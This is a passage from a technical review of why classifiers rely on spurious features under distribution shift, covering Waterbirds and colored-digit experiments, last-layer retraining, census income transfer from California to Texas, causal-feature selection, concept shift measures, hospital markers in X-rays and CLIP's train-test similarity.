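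For the AND, the predictions differ, and the one based on low sensitivity is correct. The AND of 15 bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.0009, and the AND of all 20 has about 0.00004, because the output of a rule that is almost always 0 rarely changes when one bit flips. No other rule that fits Zhou and colleagues' training data has a lower average sensitivity than the AND of all 20.

But a preference for low sensitivity can also disfavor the sparsest rules. A rule that returns the first bit uses one feature and has degree 1, but its sensitivity is 1 at every input. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* proves that, on long enough inputs, a Transformer with random weights almost never computes a rule that is sensitive at every input. It predicts that Transformers will be effectively unable to learn the first-bit rule. At the input lengths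 Abbe and colleagues tested, Transformers had no such difficulty with single bits and used them wherever a single bit could replace a longer product.

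## Experiments with planted misleading features

A frozen feature can't help a learner fit the training labels, because it never varies. In other experiments, researchers add a spurious feature that varies and usually matches the label in training. At test, they shift only this feature and leave the distribution of the relevant features unchanged. By Theorem 3 of Aaronson and colleagues, a classifier that used only the relevant features would have the same error at test as in training, so any extra error must come from using the added feature.

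One standard design adds color to MNIST's handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 have label 0 and digits 5 to 9 have label 1, as in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Most training images have the color that goes with their label. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a noisy version in which a random 25% of labels are wrong and color matches the label in 80%, 90% or 95% of training images. Shape matches the label in only 75%, so a learner that minimizes training error should rely more on color than on shape. This version therefore can't show whether a network would ignore color if shape were enough to predict the label.

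The other standard data set, Waterbirds, doesn't have this problem. Its makers cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, and the label is the type of bird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, so the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. If half the birds of each type appear on each background at test, the weight ratio on the pair is about 0.1, which is low, but enough data could make up for it.

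Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst on. Roder and Schweighofer found that a ResNet-50, a common image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% after ordinary training, compared with 93.6% on the whole test set. The network was using the background, although the bird alone determines the label.

### Geometric skew

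Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on spurious features even in tasks that look easy. In their tasks, the relevant features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in training and at test. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is a separate entry in the input, and is independent of the relevant features given the label.

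Their first explanation concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Let z be a score for the bird's shape, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and let c be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose the hardest training birds on their usual background have a z of 0.5 or −0.5, while the hardest on the wrong background have 3.5 or −3.5. The group on the wrong background is much smaller, so it is likely to contain fewer hard cases.

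A rule that uses only shape needs a weight of 2 on z to give every bird a score of at least 1. The rule

0.5z + 0.75c

does the same with smaller weights, and is the max-margin classifier for these data. But a waterbird with z = 0.5 on a land background gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the rule calls it a landbird.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let N_all be the size of the smallest weights that classify all the training examples using the relevant features alone, with scores of at least 1. Let N_min be the same quantity for the mismatched examples only. If the spurious feature is always 1 or −1, their Theorem 1 says that its weight w_sp satisfies

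1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w_sp ≤ N_all/N_min − 1.

In the bird example, N_all is 2 and N_min is about 0.29, so the theorem bounds w_sp between 0.24 and 6. As mismatched examples become rarer, N_min/N_all falls toward 0 and the lower bound rises toward 1, a weight large enough to cancel a score of 1 when the background changes. If N_min and N_all are nearly equal, the upper bound keeps w_sp close to 0.

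The theorem doesn't explain why N_min should be smaller. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that the necessary weights grow with the number of training images, both for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects. In their digit task, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose from 50% to 100%.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also give weight to a spurious feature when there is no geometric skew. This happens in Ahuja and colleagues' example with two binary features if the features take the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature whenever p, the probability that this feature matches the label, is below 1. But the first step of gradient descent changes the weights on the relevant and spurious features in proportion to 1 and 2p − 1, so with p = 0.9 the spurious feature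 gets 80% as much weight as the relevant one. Later steps correct this very slowly because the updates shrink as the classifier fits the data better.

Theorem 2 covers any of these easy tasks without a geometric skew. After training for time t, the spurious feature's contribution to the score, divided by that of the relevant features, is at most a constant times

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t.

The lower bound also shrinks only as 1/ln t, so halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Ahuja and colleagues proved the same kind of slow decline, and their entropy penalty speeds it up.

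To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one in which a spurious feature matched the label and one in which it didn't. For a second training set, they repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the second set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature's strength and its link to the label. This held for a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that statistical skew affects nonlinear models too.

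Neither mechanism contradicts Theorem 4 of Aaronson and colleagues, which requires enough data for the class of rules. A geometric skew can cause errors when there are too few mismatched examples for a rich class of rules. A statistical skew may leave a weight on the spurious feature that is too small to cause errors within the feature's training range, but large enough to cause them when the feature takes larger values.

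More data helped in the colored-digit experiment of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). With 500 training images, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 69%, compared with 82% for a model given only gray images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90% and 93%.

Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their training photos of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal, and then tinted all the test photos green. A ResNet lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, although the tint had no correlation with the label. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two color channels. But later work found that a network can come to depend on a feature that has no correlation with the label at all.

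### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Each input has the form

x = (sum over core features of y·z_j·m_j) + (sum over background features of z_j·m_j).

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the m_j are orthogonal directions. The strengths z_j are independent and lie between 0 and 1 in training. At test, the core strengths have the same distribution, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. The background features are independent of the label in both training and test, and the core features determine the label without noise.

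A training example changes a rectified linear unit's incoming weights only if the unit is active on it, meaning its output is above 0. (Weight decay separately shrinks all the weights a little at each step.) Early in training, many units each become active mostly on one class.

Suppose a unit responds to dogs but not cats, and a background feature, such as brightness, averages 0.5 for both. In a linear network, dogs would push the unit's weight on brightness up by an average of 0.5, and cats would push it down by the same amount. With a rectified linear unit, cats have no effect because the unit isn't active on them, so the weight on brightness grows even though brightness carries no information about the label. This wouldn't happen if the average brightness were 0.

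When the background strengths turn negative at test, they reduce the unit's activity and may silence it, in which case the core features it detects contribute nothing to the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of the units end up with total core and background weights of about the same order, ignoring logarithmic factors. The training loss approaches 0 while the test loss does not. The test loss here is hinge loss, which is positive whenever the correct side's score is below 1, so the result doesn't by itself give the number of wrong labels. In a linear network with d inputs, the weight on each background feature stays below about 1/√d.

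This is the hardest case so far for Aaronson and colleagues' account. The true rule can be extremely sparse, because the sign of any single core feature gives the label whenever its strength isn't 0. A learner that looked for the rule with the fewest directions would therefore succeed. Ordinary training instead returns a network that also uses the background features. These belong to A, and their training and test values don't overlap, so the theorems give no guarantee.

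The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added red borders to CIFAR-10 photos, with the redness uncorrelated with the label, and found marked color differences in the features a ResNet learned. They also trained new networks to reproduce the representations of large pretrained networks on ordinary training images. The new networks did about as well as the pretrained ones on the training distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones. Zhang and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. But matching a pretrained network on the training images doesn't determine what a new network does on very different images, so a lack of overlap could explain the result without contamination.

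### Retraining the last layer

A network may compute the relevant features and still give the wrong answer because its last layer puts too much weight on the spurious ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background in the training data. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with a plain gray background.

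| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary background | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds identified birds well once gray replaced the misleading background. The gray background was also new to the network, so any contamination by background features did little harm here.

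Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one to a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photos of celebrities, where the label is hair color and gender is the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training frequencies of the groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped with the common combinations.

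The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features, but the researchers found similar results without pretraining. In one test, each image had a simple misleading digit in the top half and the relevant picture in the bottom half. Some networks were wrong on every image in the worst group, yet with a new last layer they could classify the relevant picture with high accuracy. The main exception was when the digit correlated perfectly with the label and the relevant picture was a photo of a car or truck, which is much harder to classify. Accuracy with a new last layer was then much lower.

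Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later varied the mix of groups separately in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining generally helped only if the second mix was better balanced than the first. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on the same mix. The improvement therefore comes mainly from better overlap, which the last layer can use with little compute because the other layers already supply useful features.

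Roder and Schweighofer's results on data with no birds on mismatched backgrounds fit this explanation. When the data included such birds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%. Without them, ordinary training reached 33.4% and retraining only 15.1%. In that case the bird and the background both fit the labels perfectly, so the new layer had no examples that could separate them.

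Retraining the last layer does not always remove a network's dependence on spurious features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) questions the assumption that networks learn both relevant and spurious features and go wrong only in the last layer. It proves that gradient descent prioritizes a shortcut when the true rule is an XOR.

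### Results for newer models

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, still have this weakness. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the representations of two such models, CLIP and SigLIP 2. When bird type and background had a 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. When the correlation was perfect, it fell to 24.5% and 21.9%. Both models did better than that, at about 51%, when they classified the birds by matching images to text descriptions, without any training on Waterbirds.

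Zhang and colleagues conjectured that diverse pretraining makes irrelevant features combine more linearly, rather than removing them, and that this would reduce contamination. Zaazou and Thomas provide some support for the linearity premise. They compared the representation of an object on a background with the sum of the representations of each alone. The similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2 and 0.8 for CLIP, but only 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on labeled ImageNet photos. However, the failures on Waterbirds show that a classifier can still use the background to predict the label when the representation is nearly additive.

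Zaazou and Thomas also trained the representation to ignore backgrounds. They cut out many objects, placed each one on random backgrounds, averaged the representations of that object's images, and trained the model to return that average whatever the background. When the correlation was perfect, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.8% for CLIP and 92.7% for SigLIP 2. Ordinary training on the same composite images reached only 71.4% and 76.8%, so the new images alone don't account for the gain.

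Roder and Schweighofer instead trained a small network on 287 roughly outlined examples to find the bird in each image, then swapped the backgrounds automatically. This gave a worst-group accuracy of about 92% without any mismatched birds in the original data. Both methods create the missing combinations, and both rely on someone knowing that the background doesn't determine the label. If it did, the artificial images would have the wrong labels.

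Of the models that Roder and Schweighofer tested without training them on the task, Qwen3-VL did best on Waterbirds, with 70.6% accuracy in the worst group. It was instructed to ignore the background, and its performance dropped significantly without that instruction. Results vary greatly with the task. On one set of generated images of four dog breeds, CLIP reached 90.3% accuracy in the worst group, while a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 34.5%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in CLIP's pretraining data and to weaker links between breed and background.

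Language models can learn planted shortcuts too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on 4,038 of these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion when ambiance was mentioned. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a model's tendency to write "I hope it is correct" after two-part math problems to its training examples. Adding examples without the phrase, or removing those with it, changed how often the model wrote it. The second case concerns generated text rather than a classifier's label, but in both cases an incidental pattern in the training data carried over to new inputs.

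### Combining many spurious features

A classifier that uses spurious features may do better with many of them than with a few. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. The first model gives a brown dog on grass scores of 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow, because the training cows stood on grass. The second gives it 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel, because the training camels were brown. Both are wrong, but averaging their scores gives the right answer, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel.

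In a theoretical version with three classes, each model uses two relevant features and three spurious ones, and no two models share a feature. At test, each spurious feature independently has probability p of losing its link to the label and pointing to a random class. The accuracy of two models averaged together is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729,

which is about 97% for p = 0.9. Each model alone gets about 86.5%, if ties count as half wrong, as they do in the formula for the average. (Lin and colleagues' own formula for a single model, 1 − p³/9, gives 92%.) The average does better because at least four of its six spurious features must point to the same wrong class before it can fail.

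One experiment tested the averaging of two networks on digits with 32 colored patches, each of which matched the digit perfectly in training. With p = 0.7 at test, the networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 71.8% separately, and averaging them raised accuracy to 78.6%. With p = 0.9, averaging raised accuracy less, from about 26% to 29.3%. With a single patch, averaging helped little because both networks learned the same spurious feature.

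The same explanation may apply to large models. Lin and colleagues examined a method that averages CLIP's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet. The averaged model had a mean accuracy of 63.0% on five shifted test sets, compared with 58.1% for the model before that training and 53.8% for the model after it. As in the example of the brown dog, the averaged model was right on many images that both of the others got wrong, but this doesn't prove that the extra features were spurious.

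The theorems don't say that a classifier must fail without overlap, so averaging can still help even though the combined classifier looks worse on overlap than either of its parts. Combining them adds more shifting features to A, which can only lower the weight ratio. The benefit of averaging depends on the spurious features failing separately. If a change of camera or location makes all of them point to the same wrong class, using more of them gives no protection.

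## Measurements on naturally shifted census, hospital and image data

In the experiments with planted features, researchers knew which features determined the label and changed only the others. When a classifier moves from one state or hospital to another, many features shift at once, the labeling rule may change too, and nobody knows exactly which features are relevant. Aaronson and colleagues tried their account on such a shift, using census data.

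### Predicting income in Texas from Californian data

Aaronson and colleagues used the 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a classifier on Californians and tested it on Texans. They kept only people in California's 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. Ten features from a standard version of the task, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours, take up 287 of the 711 columns. The other columns come from related prediction tasks and may have little to do with income.

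The classifier was logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns and predicts a high income if the total is large enough. An L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the weights set many of them to 0. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the Californians into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The table shows balanced accuracy for eight of these strengths, averaged over the five splits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people above the income threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

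| Penalty (strongest = 1) | Columns used | California validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 1/5 | 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 1/27 | 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 1/141 | 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 1/500 | 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 1/2,500 | 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 1/25,000 | 701 | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| 1/500,000 | 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 86.8% with about 102 columns and falls to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy in California hardly changes over the same range, so weakening the penalty to include more columns does harm only when the classifier is used in Texas.

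The number of columns explains only part of the fall. In Texas, the fall is 1.4 percentage points as the model goes from 102 to 604 columns, but 5.6 points as it goes from 672 to 702, including 1.7 points with about one extra column. Over those last 30 columns, the penalty becomes 200 times weaker, which also allows larger weights on columns already in use. The size of the weights may therefore matter as well as sparsity, although Theorem 4 does not include it.

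A large weight on birthplace, for example, could do harm. Few Californians but many Texans were born in Texas, so an error in the weight on that column would barely affect results in California but could affect much of the Texan test set. Californians born in Texas have also all moved to another state, so their incomes may be a poor guide to those of people who stayed. Aaronson and colleagues don't identify the columns responsible, so this is only a possible explanation.

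The sparsest rules weren't the most robust. With 8 to 102 columns, the gap between California and Texas stays between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and adding columns improves the classifier in both states. The penalty is also easy to choose without labels from Texas. The setting with the best validation accuracy in California uses 449 columns and scores only 0.6 points below the best setting in Texas.

Aaronson and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the two states for each column. The largest distance among the columns in use rises at around 100 columns, where Texas accuracy starts to fall. They caution that this is an illustration and doesn't verify the condition in their theorems, which concerns the joint distribution on A, including the unknown features of the true rule. The rise in distance is also partly automatic, since the largest value is unlikely to fall as the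 number of columns grows.

Measuring one column at a time could miss a lack of overlap that the encoding creates. Every Californian has a 1 in exactly one of the birthplace columns. The researchers dropped categories that occur only in Texas, so a Texan born somewhere that none of the Californians were born has a 0 in every birthplace column. No Californian has that combination, even if each column looks similar in the two states.

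Even with perfect overlap, the theory's upper bound on the error would be much higher than the error measured in the experiment. The best classifier is wrong about 12% of the time in California and 13% in Texas. If no other sparse rule does much better, opt is about 0.12 and λ, the lowest sum of the two errors, is about 0.25. Theorem 9 then guarantees only that the error in Texas is at most about 38%.

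### Causal features against all features

A common proposal is to keep only the features that cause the label, on the grounds that causal mechanisms stay the same when the surroundings change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set divided naturally into groups, so they could train on some groups and test on another.

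The researchers used published studies to sort each task's features by hand. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the label or that both affect it and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking were classed as causal, but obesity was only arguably causal because insulin therapy can also raise weight. High blood pressure was classed as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps cause it. The income task had 23 features, of which 15 were arguably causal and four were causal.

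In all 16 tasks, classifiers with access to every feature had the highest accuracy on both the training groups and the new group, up to statistical error. Classifiers using the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, classifiers restricted to causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The causal classifiers lost significantly more accuracy on the new group than the all-feature classifiers did in seven tasks, and lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority label for everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group.

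Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and few significantly beat the full set. Those that did were all in a task about predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, though it surely affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but if the new group of students practiced skills that were rare in training, overlap would be missing on a relevant feature.

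This result is mostly compatible with the census experiment, even though a classifier with 102 columns beat one with 702 there. Nastl and Hardt tuned every classifier on data from the training groups. In the census experiment, the same kind of tuning leads to 449 columns and far higher accuracy in Texas than the rules with 8 or 10 columns. Accuracy fell when the L1 penalty was nearly removed, which tuning avoids. Random subsets are also a weak test of sparsity, because they usually leave out something useful, whereas the L1 penalty tends to keep the most predictive columns.

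The theorems treat causes and effects of the label alike, since Feat(f) contains any feature on which the correct label depends. A doctor infers an illness from its symptoms, and the inference still works in a new town if the illness produces the same symptoms there. Causal links can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Even the sparsest possible rule can fail, like the one that identifies dogs by the indoor scene.

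Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reexamined the three tasks in which causal features did worst compared with all features. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had categorized as causal or arguably causal were among those whose link to the label changed most between groups, including birthplace and race in the income task. The links for many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were miscategorized or unmeasured causes were interfering. A third possibility is that the mix of people differed between groups. If the people born in a given country are better educated in one state than in another, the link between birthplace and income differs even when the same rule determines everyone's income.

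Their simulation shows when a causal predictor wins. The quantity to predict is

y = ax + s·(b · r) + noise,

where x is a cause, r is a list of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, using all the features gives the better predictions at test. If s becomes −1, using only x does.

A version with a single non-causal feature, r, shows how large the shift must be before dropping that feature lowers the error. Let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor trained on both features learns x + r and has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² at test. A predictor that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². The two errors are equal at s = ½, so including r lowers the error until its link to y has lost half its strength. When the link reverses completely (s = −1), the error is 5 with both features and 2 with x alone. On this account,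 predictors using all features did better in the 16 tasks because the non-causal links kept enough of their strength, and a harsher shift could change the ranking.

Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation based on overlap. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chances of each label in every group, then the best possible classifier for one group is also the best for the others. For example, if 70% of people with a certain set of answers earn more than $50,000, "yes" is the best prediction for them however common they are. It is still the best prediction if the share drops to 60% in a new group, so the same classifier can remain the best after moderate changes in the labeling rule. Gradient boosting and similar methods often come close to the best possible classifier on tables with few features, which leaves little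 room for improvement by selecting causal features.

### How often the labeling rule itself changes

Most theorems about overlap assume covariate shift, in which the labeling rule stays the same. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) checked how common covariate shift is across 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular data sets. Concept shift, in which the labeling rule changes, was the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary training, and the choice of model and its settings mattered more.

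*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) analyzed 7,650 pairs from three tabular data sets and again found concept shift more common than covariate shift. In image data, covariate shift seems to dominate. The paper attributes this difference to missing variables, since a photo usually contains everything needed to label it, while a table often leaves out variables that matter.

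A missing variable can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose that everywhere, 80% of graduates who speak English well earn more than $50,000, but only 30% of other graduates do. In a place where 90% of graduates speak English well, 75% of graduates earn more than $50,000. Where only 20% speak English well, 40% do. If the data include education but not English ability, the best prediction of whether a graduate earns more than $50,000 therefore changes from "yes" in the first place to "no" in the second. If the data also include English ability, the rule is the same in both places and only the mix of people differs. The weight ratio for graduates who don't speak English well is then 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13.

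Two methods estimate how much of the increase in a classifier's error comes from concept shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) describes DISDE, which compares the training and test error rates on a mix of inputs that both distributions can produce. It attributes the difference to concept shift and the rest of the increase to covariate shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) instead calculates the error that would result if only the inputs changed, and attributes the rest of the increase to the change in labels.

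The two methods can divide the same loss differently. Suppose a classifier trained in one state is wrong about 10% of graduates and 20% of other people there, but in a second state it is wrong about 25% of graduates and 20% of others. Graduates are 60% of people in the first state and 40% in the second, so the overall error rises from 14% to 22%. On a shared mix of half graduates and half others, the error would be 15% with the first state's labels and 22.5% with the second's, so DISDE with this mix attributes 7.5 of the 8 points to concept shift. The other method uses the second state's population, where the error would be 16% if the labels followed the first state's pattern, and attributes 6 points to concept shift. Concept shift is the main cause of the loss in this example under both methods.

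*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* points out that the usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the training rule and the test rule over a set of inputs, but the training distribution doesn't determine a rule for inputs it never produces. When overlap is missing, the measure can therefore take any value. For example, if every test photo has a yellow pixel and no training photo does, the data can't show whether the rule changed for photos with a yellow pixel, even if the test photos are labeled.

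The paper's alternative uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. This pairs each training input mainly with nearby test inputs, and the measure of concept shift is the average difference between the labels within the pairs. In the pixel example, photos of similar animals would be paired, and the measure would be 0 if their labels match and 1 if the labels are reversed. That is sensible, but the measure can't always distinguish a change of rule from a boundary that lies between paired inputs. If "medium build" ends at 185 pounds, and the training men weigh 184 pounds and the test men 186, all of them of medium height, the measured concept shift is as large as possible even though the rule hasn't changed.

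Some methods also locate the change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups with a large loss of accuracy. An expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest loss worth reporting. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces SGShift, which looks for a correction to the original classifier that recovers the lost performance with as few features as possible. On partly artificial data, where the researchers knew which features' relationship to the label had changed, SGShift identified those features much better than the alternatives. It uses sparsity in a new way, by assuming that the difference between the old and new rules involves few features, even if the rules themselves involve many.

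### Hospital markers and other site signals

A well-known example of a classifier using the wrong feature comes from medical imaging. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia.

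In data from a single hospital, a marker that is the same in every image is a frozen feature. Researchers often pool images from several hospitals to try to make a classifier more general, but if the hospitals have different disease rates, the marker becomes useful for predicting labels. The weight ratio on a marker from a new hospital is 0, so the theorems give no guarantee for a network that depends on it. Pooling still helps with other features because it widens the range of patients and scanners. Balancing the disease rates between hospitals would avoid the problem with markers, as in the Waterbirds experiments with equal groups.

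Unlike a metal marker, which a technician can cover up, some signals of an image's origin may be impossible to see. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to perceive. Nobody can write down Feat(h) for such a network, so nobody can check overlap on it.

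### Averages that hide failures

Researchers comparing many classifiers have often found that those with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually have higher accuracy on a shifted test set too. Some took this as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues show that the pattern can hold on average over a whole test set even when it fails for most of its examples.

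Suppose that network A is more accurate than network B at the hospital where both were trained. At a second hospital, the patients fall into two groups, one with a quarter of the patients and the other with the rest. A classifies 100% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger group correctly, for an average of 85%. B classifies 70% and 84% correctly, for an average of 80.5%. A has the higher average, even though B is more accurate on the group that contains three-quarters of the patients.

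To look for such groups, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of networks for each task and recorded which test examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for the test subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the training distribution. The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. On these subsets, networks that were more accurate on the training distribution tended to be less accurate.

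| Task and test set | Test examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding in a chest X-ray, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumors in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in photos, another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumors in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
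| Animals in camera-trap photos, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in pictures, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The X-ray networks were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between training and test accuracy was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best networks at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second.

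A search over so many possible subsets might succeed by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on networks they hadn't used in the search. The correlation for X-rays was also still negative, though weaker, when the two sets of networks had different architectures. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near 0 on the images that networks most often got wrong, so the method isn't just selecting hard cases. These checks are convincing evidence that the results hold for new networks, but they use the same images, so they don't directly show which future patients are at risk.

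In the camera-trap task, the selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photos left out showed animals in the middle of the frame in daylight, like those in training. The X-ray subset had almost the same share of images without any finding as the whole collection (39% versus 38%), but a category of pleural conditions was more common (68% versus 61%). The subset also differed in patients' sex and race. These differences are statistically significant, but a seven-point difference is too small to explain why training and test accuracy are related so differently in the subset.

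Distance from the training data doesn't identify these subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the test images farthest from the training images in the representation of CLIP, a vision-language model. The correlation on those images was often positive, in some cases more strongly than on random subsets. This fits the claim that overlap matters only on some features. An image can differ from all the training images in ways that no network uses, or be close to them and still show an animal against a misleading background.

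Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to spurious features, but concept shift could produce the same pattern. If the fifth hospital system applied a different standard for what counts as a finding, a network that had learned the original standard more exactly would disagree with the new labels more often on borderline images. OODSelect would pick out those images, and λ would be large for them. To tell the two explanations apart, radiologists could relabel a sample of the subset by the standard used in training. If the stronger networks then did better than the weaker ones, the different labeling standard was the cause. If they still did worse, they were relying on something that doesn't predict findings in the fifth system.

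## Evidence from large pretrained models

Networks trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photos, usually do badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, does much better. This may be because it learned features that carry over from photos to drawings, or because its training images included so many drawings that sketches and paintings are not out of distribution for it.

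### Removing images that resemble the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed images from LAION-400M, a public training set of captioned web images, and retrained CLIP from scratch. They first removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. To compare two images, they used an existing CLIP model to represent each as a vector and took the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

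By this measure, CLIP was more accurate on test sketches that were more similar to images in LAION. It correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbor had a similarity of 0.38. This doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because an unusual sketch may be hard to classify for other reasons.

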